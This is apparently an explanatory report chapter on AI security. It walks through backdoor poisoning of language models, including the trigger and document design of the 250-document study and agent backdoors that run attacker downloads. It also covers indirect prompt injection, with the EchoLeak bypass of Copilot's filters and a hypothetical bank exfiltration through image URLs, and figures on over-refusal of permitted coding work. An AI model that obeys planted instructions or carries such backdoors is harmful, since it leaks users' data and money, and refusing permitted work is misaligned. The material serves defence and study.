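The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The study tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

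The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as many. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three times. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

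To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

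The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For a model with P parameters trained on 20P tokens, the poisoned share of the training data is 420,000 / (20P).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
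| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. One plausible reason is that the extra clean text never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish. An attacker could use it to make a model useless on certain pages, but not to leak secrets or carry out commands. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly on a newly trained model. It also says nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion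 of one web page could make that page longer.

Souly and colleagues planted a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But fine-tuning data usually comes from a developer's own staff and contractors, so an attacker would need an insider or access to something like the bank's stored chats. The team didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive fine-tuning on clean data. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly faded as clean training continued.

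### From gibberish to harmful actions

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model leak data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built LipNeXt, tested harmful behaviour more directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

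One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's machines. Hu and colleagues planted the backdoor in two ways, and the more effective one used ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter agent, the largest of the three, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The other method used documents that imitated conversations with an agent, and its rate was only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

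These attacks needed far more documents than the gibberish attack. At 0.1%, the attacker supplied about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%, with only one training run at each level. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for a simple behaviour, but nobody has shown this for a dangerous behaviour that survives the process of turning a model into an agent.

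The evidence on model size is mixed too. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, with no trigger. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the poison moved the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept proportionally less of the effect than small ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The trigger may explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning examples can correct an opinion that affects every answer but seldom change a rule that applies only in rare circumstances. Even the largest of these models are small by current standards. Researchers have planted backdoors in somewhat larger models during training. For example, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies language-switching backdoors planted this way in models of up to 24 billion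 parameters.

### Poisoned models and tampered components

The bank may never touch the original training data, because it starts from another organisation's model. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts that model before the bank receives it. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through something they obtain from others. A dishonest developer can publish a backdoored model, or an intruder can replace an honest developer's file on a download site. Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained ready-trained networks in 2017 and found that the usual channels would often have allowed such a substitution.

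An attacker may be able to do harm through a model file without changing the model's behaviour. Some file formats store both the model's numbers and instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, is the best-known example. An attacker who puts a program into such a file can take over the computer that opens it before anyone has tested the model's answers.

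Attackers can also corrupt a machine-learning system through the many software packages it relies on that outsiders maintain. If an attacker steals one maintainer's password and publishes a tampered version of a package, every organisation that updates automatically will install it.

Agents also use tool servers, which are programs that let them do things such as search files or send email. If the bank connected its assistant to a malicious tool server for email, the server's operator could copy every message that passed through it. The operator could also return text containing hidden instructions for the assistant, which is an indirect prompt injection. Reviewing a remote server once, before connecting it, gives limited protection because the operator can change it afterwards.

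### Why testing rarely reveals an unknown trigger

Suppose the bank suspects a backdoor in a language model it has downloaded. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, so there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years. The bank also doesn't know how long the trigger is or what the model will do when the trigger appears.

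Testers can often follow a gradient towards an adversarial example, but inputs similar to a well-made backdoor's trigger give little sign that the backdoor exists. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that closely resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. General ability tests don't reveal backdoors either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests before agent training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

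Specialised scanners look for traces of poisoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the model write freely in the hope that it will reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned data, including the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on a model whose trigger was a manner of writing, namely obsessive talk about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. This was a single, deliberately subtle case, and a trigger that is a fixed phrase might well surface more often.

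Another scanner examines the model's parameters without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. When the attacker knew which parameters the scanner examined and adjusted the training to avoid detection, it found none of 16. These backdoors still worked every time in the eight models where this was tested. Many defences against evasion have also failed against attackers who knew how they worked and adapted.

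Backdoors can also be hard to find by looking inside the model, because they needn't appear as separate components. The road-sign networks of Gu and colleagues had groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. But Lasnier and colleagues found that their language-switching triggers largely worked through parts the model already used to control its output language. They think defenders may be able to exploit this overlap.

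Backdoor scanners can look better in trials than they would in practice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US programme on detecting backdoors, describes test sets in which about half the models were poisoned. If a public library held a million models and 100 were poisoned, a scanner that caught every one but also flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 100 for each real backdoor.

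### Defences and their limits

Provenance records show where each part of a dataset or model came from and who changed it. Developers can use them to favor trusted sources and trace problems, but a trusted source can still contain poisoned data, as the Wikipedia attack shows. A hash shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded the hash. A digital signature also ties the file to a named publisher, so the bank can detect whether an intruder has replaced it. Neither shows what the model learned, so the dishonest firm in the BadNets scenario could have put a genuine signature on its backdoored network.

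File formats such as safetensors store only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening a file doesn't run code, but the numbers may still encode a backdoor. A component inventory lists every model, dataset, package and tool server that a system uses, with its version. When a component is found to be malicious, an organization can use the inventory to check quickly whether it is affected, though this doesn't prevent attacks by itself. The inventory has to stay current, which is hard when components update themselves.

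Filtering training data works best on material that looks strange. Graf and colleagues report that having a language model rewrite the documents removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims about brands. Filters must also be very thorough if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. If an attacker planted 25,000, a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave 250. Graf and colleagues suggest removing or separately filtering user comments, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, though this would also exclude much honest writing.

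Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, whatever caused them. If the bank blocks its assistant from running downloaded programs, a backdoor that tries to run one will fail even if nobody knows the trigger. This block won't stop a backdoor that makes the assistant vouch for a fraudulent transfer, because vouching for transfers is part of its job.

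## How do attacks through prompts and documents work?

An attacker can take control of a language model through text that the model reads while it is running, without corrupting the model itself. This works because a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from the material it is working on.

When a customer asks the bank's assistant about recent payments, the application joins the system prompt, the customer's question and the payment records into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts its answer one token at a time. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a payment record. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is only a tendency learned from examples, so the model may still follow a payment record that looks enough like an instruction.

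Programmers solved the similar problem of SQL injection in databases by using parameterised queries. These fix the command first and leave a slot for whatever a website's visitor types. The database treats anything in the slot as a value to look up, even if it reads like a command.

Language models have no such slot. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about this, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model may follow it because, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'", with no distinction between the recruiter's instructions and the text of the CV.

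### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks work because models learn from examples what to refuse, and a request unlike those examples may get through. Developers can make a model refuse more, but it may then turn away legitimate work. When Anthropic tested its models as coding assistants, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests but completed only 91.6% of permitted ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0% and completed 99.8%. Many developers also run classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, but these raise false alarms too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report released with the model, says the company has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false alarms. The card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

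In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the instructions of whoever built the application. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Perez and Ribeiro with identifying two main types in 2022. One makes the model do a different task, and the other makes it reveal its hidden instructions, as when a customer gets a bank's assistant to recite its system prompt. People don't always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, and *EchoLeak* lists a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as a prompt injection.

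In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts hostile text somewhere the model will read it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with hidden text on a web page, which caused a chatbot to override its system's rules. The user is usually the victim, and the attacker gains whatever access the user has given the assistant. For example, if a bank has set its database permissions properly, a customer who injects his own chat with the bank should reach only his own accounts, but a stranger who injects that chat from outside can reach them too. The attack also scales well, since one web page can hijack any vulnerable agent that reads it.

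### An injection at the bank

Suppose the bank's assistant can show images in its answers, such as a map of the nearest branch. A browser displays an image by requesting it from a web address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the whole request. This gives the stranger who sends one-penny payments a way to get information out.

An attacker sends a bank customer a penny, with a payment reference containing instructions for the bank's AI assistant to include an image from the attacker's server and write the customer's balance into the image's address. Nothing happens until the customer asks the assistant about recent payments. The application then fetches the payment records, including the attacker's reference, and adds them to the prompt. If the model follows the instructions, its answer contains the image, the customer's browser requests it, and the balance appears in the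 attacker's server log. The customer sees a normal list of payments and perhaps a broken image.

The theft works only if the same system can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. An assistant without access to accounts would have no balance to leak. If it never read text from strangers, it would never see the instruction. If it couldn't load images or contact outside servers, the balance would stay in the chat window. The bank can therefore prevent this theft by removing any one of these abilities, even if the model remains as easy to fool.

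Other kinds of harm can happen without any data leaving the bank. For example, if the assistant could transfer money, the stranger's text might trigger a transfer.

An email account meets all three conditions by itself, because it holds private messages, receives messages from strangers and can send replies. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers said they had given agents access to their email. Only 20% said they had given them access to financial accounts, but an agent that reads someone's email may see bank statements and password resets.

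### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, carried out an attack much like this one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. The team found the flaw in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. They assumed an attacker who had no account at the target company and could only send an employee an email.

The email contained instructions for Copilot, written as an ordinary business request. Later, when the employee asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put the most sensitive details it had found into a web address in its answer. The address then loaded automatically as an image, which sent the details to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to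 open a link or an attachment, although he did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft had safeguards against each part of this attack, and Aim Labs got past all of them. A classifier was meant to catch injected instructions, but it missed these because they were worded like a message to a person. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that fetched other web pages on request, so Aim Labs used it to pass the data on. The email also asked Copilot not to mention it, which left the employee with no sign of where the attack came from.

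Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after its discovery, so customers didn't have to install anything. The two companies made the flaw public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

EchoLeak was at most the first known zero-click prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", though Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of any kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email that made Copilot collect private messages, but the victim had to click a link before the data left. The main lesson of EchoLeak for developers is that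 several imperfect filters in a row didn't form a reliable barrier, because the researchers could find a way past each one separately.

### Injections by real attackers

The best evidence of real use in 2026 comes from two searches of the public web for hidden instructions to AI agents, by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises both. Google drew on a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month, mainly blogs, forums and comment sections. Many of the instructions it found were pranks or harmless requests, such as telling an agent to write like a bird. Others were meant to steal passwords for online services, manipulate search results or make an agent delete its user's files.

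Forcepoint found attempts at financial fraud. One page contained every detail of a PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Another was meant to direct an agent's payments to a donation link. A third injection appeared on many sites and seemed to test which AI systems would respond. The attackers mostly hid the text from human readers, for instance by shrinking it to a single pixel or making it nearly transparent.

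Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This shows growing interest, but without the underlying count it doesn't show how common the attacks are. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought that identical templates on different sites pointed to organised tools. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing such tools. The searches prove that people are trying to rob AI agents' users, but not that any agent has made a payment to them.

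Some attacks on AI tools in 2026 did have victims, but they may not have been prompt injections. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware that struck software developers in May and June. The first compromised more than 170 software packages and reached two OpenAI employees' devices, from which the attackers stole some credentials. The malware used the configuration files of AI coding assistants to keep running, which a program can do without manipulating a model.

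Companies have also used prompt injections. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, used prompts to request data from the computers of AI agents' users. Any agent that complied would have exposed its user's private data. The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse of its services and said in December 2026 that it would stop.

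### Training models to resist, and filtering what they read

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. They can also add filters, which Anthropic calls probes, to inspect each document or web page before the model acts on it. Some Anthropic products have an "auto mode" that adds a classifier to block dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past two separate checks.

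The table shows the attack success rates that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both models were set to reason at length before acting. The safeguards are probes in the coding and computer use tests, and auto mode in the browsing tests. "Tasks hijacked" counts the test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Setting | Model | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Tasks hijacked, model alone | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Tasks hijacked, with safeguards |
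|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was far harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in every setting, and the safeguards helped most in web browsing. But a model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Attempts to hijack Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded only 0.82% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, but 29.7% of the time when it browsed the web without safeguards.

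The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from the zero in the last row. That result covers only attacks that Anthropic collected for its own test, with auto mode on. Anthropic ran the other tests too, using an attack program from the security company Gray Swan. It points out that the test attackers had advantages a criminal would usually lack, since they could practise on the test scenarios and try 200 times on each. In the coding test, however, the attack program had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks tuned to a particular defence do much better than attacks prepared in advance, so the coding figures may make Opus 5 look more secure than it is.

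Anthropic also compared its models with competitors' on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked on a range of models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any difference in safeguards would have favoured the competitors. But the attacks were a fixed list, and Anthropic warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security.

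Competitors' reports are hard to compare with these figures. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered tests of only one kind of access, using attacks the company already knew about.

Anthropic reports that its later models are at least as resistant. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, but Anthropic also warns in the card that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer use. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks that used a graphical interface.

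Even a low success rate can leave many victims. A single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 about 0.2% of the time. If 100,000 agents each read one hostile page and the same rate applied, about 200 would follow its instructions. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, worked 17.8% of the time in a graphical setting without safeguards, and that attacks had succeeded against 78.6% of targets by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, attacks would have succeeded against virtually all targets by then. Some tasks were evidently much harder to hijack than others, and an attacker who can choose the task will choose an easy one.

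*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more injections left them easier to hijack. Developers need a variety of attacks more than a large number of them, because a large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times.

Filters vary just as much in quality. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filter, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. David C is most sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He thinks it is more useful to mark outside text clearly as data, a technique that Microsoft has tested. This too makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

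These defences can also interrupt legitimate tasks, and how often they do so is less clear than how well they protect. Anthropic's injection results for Opus 5 don't include the share of legitimate tasks that the probes or the outgoing classifier interrupted. If the bank's filter wrongly stopped 1% of 100,000 conversations a day, 1,000 customers a day would go without an answer. The bank would need to measure the filter's error rate on its own traffic to judge whether the filter was worth having.

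### Limiting permissions and asking people

The bank can also limit what the model can do, assuming it will sometimes be fooled. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule taken from a public discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who sends a penny has no right to see the customer's balance or move her money, so an assistant that has just read his payment reference shouldn't be able to send the balance anywhere or make a transfer.

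Ordinary software can enforce this limit whatever the model outputs, so it protects against new attack wordings as well as old ones. The drawback is also easy to predict, because the assistant loses every task that needs the missing permission. Customers lose little if the bank blocks all images from outside servers, but if it keeps payment references away from the assistant, they can no longer ask what a payment was for. Forcepoint makes the same distinction, considering a browsing assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk compared with an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments.

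Another option is for the agent to ask the user before doing anything risky. This works only if the request comes before the harm and shows what the agent is about to do. The Manus agent has safeguards that warn its owner when an email contains a suspicious instruction. In a first test by researchers at Salt Labs, the warning came in time. But when the researchers disguised harmless code in another email, Manus decoded and ran it before warning its owner. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

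In EchoLeak there was no obvious moment to ask the user for confirmation, because displaying an answer doesn't look risky. A bank could require confirmation for every transfer with little inconvenience, because customers already expect it. If it also asked before every lookup, customers would have to approve so many steps that they would probably stop reading them, and they might find it quicker to do the task themselves.

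### Separating control from data

A more ambitious approach is to design the system so that untrusted text can never decide what happens next. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach. David C names their 2025 work as one of the first major publications on it.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to pay Anna back for last week's dinner, and Anna has put the amount in a message. In a CaMeL system, one model sees the customer's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that finds Anna's message, extracts the amount and sends it to the account saved under Anna's name. A second model reads the message and returns the amount, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the bank's rules before each action.

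An instruction planted in the message reaches only the second model. It can make that model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the program or change who gets the money. The bank can also require the customer to approve any amount above £50 that was taken from a message. The protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this makes the design more resilient to new injection tactics. The same paper recommends the design for organisations that can't retrain the models they use. Microsoft has developed a related approach called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among the company's several layers of defence.

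CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks where the right steps depend on what a document contains. A customer might ask the assistant to read a letter from her landlord and do whatever it requires. A model would have to read the letter to write that program, but the design forbids using the letter's contents to determine the steps. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block ordinary payments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that the programs are written in a restricted form of the language Python, some of whose features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

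### Can prompt injection be fixed?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction, so developers try to impose it with training, filters and markers. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its greater privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to distrust any product that claims to stop injection. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

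He also worries about timing. SQL injection became known in the late 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design against prompt injection from the start.

Supporters of designs like CaMeL accept that the model can be fooled but think the system around it can contain the damage. EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, gives this view some support. Reddy and Gujral think that strictly separating outside emails from internal documents could have blocked it, and the attack would also have failed if Copilot's answers couldn't load external content.

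The two positions overlap. David C says that designers must first understand that the model can always be confused, and he wants them to limit its actions with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He also recommends logging what the model reads and does, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts may reveal them. He and the designers disagree mainly about what would count as a fix. One standard is that a hijacked model can't send the customer's balance to a stranger, which good design can achieve today for many tasks. Nobody has a method for meeting the stricter standard that hostile text can't influence the model at all.

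That second kind of influence can do harm by itself. The recruiter's model can give a dishonest candidate a high score without access to tools or secrets, and no limit on its actions would help, because scoring CVs is its job. The bank has the same problem if a customer asks whether a payment request looks genuine and the request contains text that leads the assistant to say it does. For such cases, David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

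## How are data and models stolen?

Prompt injection can make an assistant leak information it reads while running, such as a customer's balance. Attackers can also steal the records a model was trained on, the abilities its developer paid to build, or the model itself, whose parameters (also called weights) are stored in a file they can copy.

### Finding out who is in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose the bank trains a model on the records of customers who asked for help with debt. An employer who can tell that an applicant's record was in the training data learns that she was in debt, even if the model never reveals a record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the guessing game in which a referee flips a coin to decide whether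 the attacker sees a record from the training data or a new one from the same population.

The simplest attack uses the loss, a measure of how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that a record is a member of the training data when its loss is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, and the guesses were right 60% of the time. The attack could identify some non-members with confidence, but no members. It was always right about the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members. For the 1% with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable at identifying members, it was right only 48% of the time.

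They therefore recommend judging an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members). Suppose the employer has a list of a million people, 10,000 of whom are in the bank's debt data. The table compares two attacks he might use.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 1% |
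| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.001% |
| Members named | 6,000 | 100 |
| Non-members named | 396,000 | about 10 |
| Chance that a named person is a member | 1.5% | about 91% |
| Average accuracy on members and non-members | 60% | 50.5% |

The first attack has the higher average accuracy but is almost useless to the employer. The second exposes about a hundred people with near certainty. Rezaei and Liu (2020) had concluded in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that false alarms made the attacks of the time impractical, because most records an attacker might check are not in the training data.

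Carlini and colleagues then built a stronger attack. They trained "shadow" models of their own, some with the record in question and some without it, and fitted a bell curve to each group's losses on that record. The attack compares how likely the target model's loss is under each curve:

Λ = p(loss | record included) / p(loss | record left out)

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. The comparison corrects for easy records, which have a low loss even in models that weren't trained on them. At low false-positive rates, this attack identified ten times as many training records as earlier attacks did, but it requires training many models similar to the target. An outsider can afford that for a small fraud detector but hardly for a leading language model.

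### Getting memorised text out of a model

In data extraction, the attacker recovers the training text itself. To test for this, researchers usually give a language model 50 tokens from a known training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A model that had never seen the text would get all 50 right only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, even if it had a 50% chance of getting each token right, so a long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation.

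In the best-known demonstration on a commercial product, Milad Nasr and others found in 2023 that a simple, repetitive prompt made ChatGPT output pieces of its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries. Developers have since added filters and trained models to refuse such requests.

These measures were not enough to prevent extraction in 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages, they obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed no jailbreak for Gemini or Grok. They needed 258 jailbreak attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, which then refused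 to continue beyond the first chapter.

The attack worked unusually well on Harry Potter. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies, because they used different settings for each model. They told the four developers about the attack on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

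These percentages may not apply to models released since. The results are also weaker evidence about private data than about books, because models tend to memorise repeated text more readily. A famous novel probably appears in web data many times, in copies and quotations, whereas a bank customer's chat may appear only once. The bank still can't assume that its stored chats are safe, since even one memorised account number would be a leak.

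### Copying a simple model exactly

An attacker can sometimes work out a model's parameters from its answers, which is the strictest form of model extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed how in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. The conversion is easy to reverse:

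log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The left side is called the log-odds. The attacker chooses the features x and sees p, so each query gives a linear equation whose d + 1 unknowns are the d weights and b. If the service returns exact probabilities and none of the equations follows from the others, d + 1 queries are enough.

Suppose the bank's fraud model has two features, whether the payee is new and whether the payment goes abroad. For a domestic payment to a known payee, both features are 0 and the model returns a fraud probability of 0.119. The log-odds are about −2, so the intercept b is −2. A new domestic payee gives 0.269, or log-odds of −1, so the first weight is 1. A known payee abroad gives 0.731, or log-odds of 1, so the second weight is 3. The attacker can calculate that a new payee abroad would score −2 + 1 + 3 = 2, a probability of about 0.88, without querying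 the bank's model. With 100 features he would need 101 queries. He could then search his own copy for transfers that the bank would let through, and the bank would see none of the failed attempts.

If the bank returned only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", the attacker could not set up these equations. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker could still extract a model by finding the boundary between the two answers, but this takes many more queries.

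### Copying one layer of a language model

Researchers have recovered one layer of a commercial language model this way, but nobody has recovered all the parameters of a large one. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploits how such models select tokens. The final layer multiplies a list of h numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

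If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model's hidden dimension, h, is 2,048, every list of 50,000 scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. An attacker who collects enough lists will find that, after the first 2,048, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and so learns h. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover the model's output matrix, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the scores.

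The team extracted this layer from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width, h, of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI, for example, has a setting that adjusts a token's score, and it stopped customers from using this setting to work out scores that the service didn't display. The attack revealed a model's width and one matrix, which isn't enough to make a working copy.

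### Copying abilities through answers

A competitor may be able to copy a model's abilities without its parameters, through distillation. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to answer in the same way. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the other model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones.

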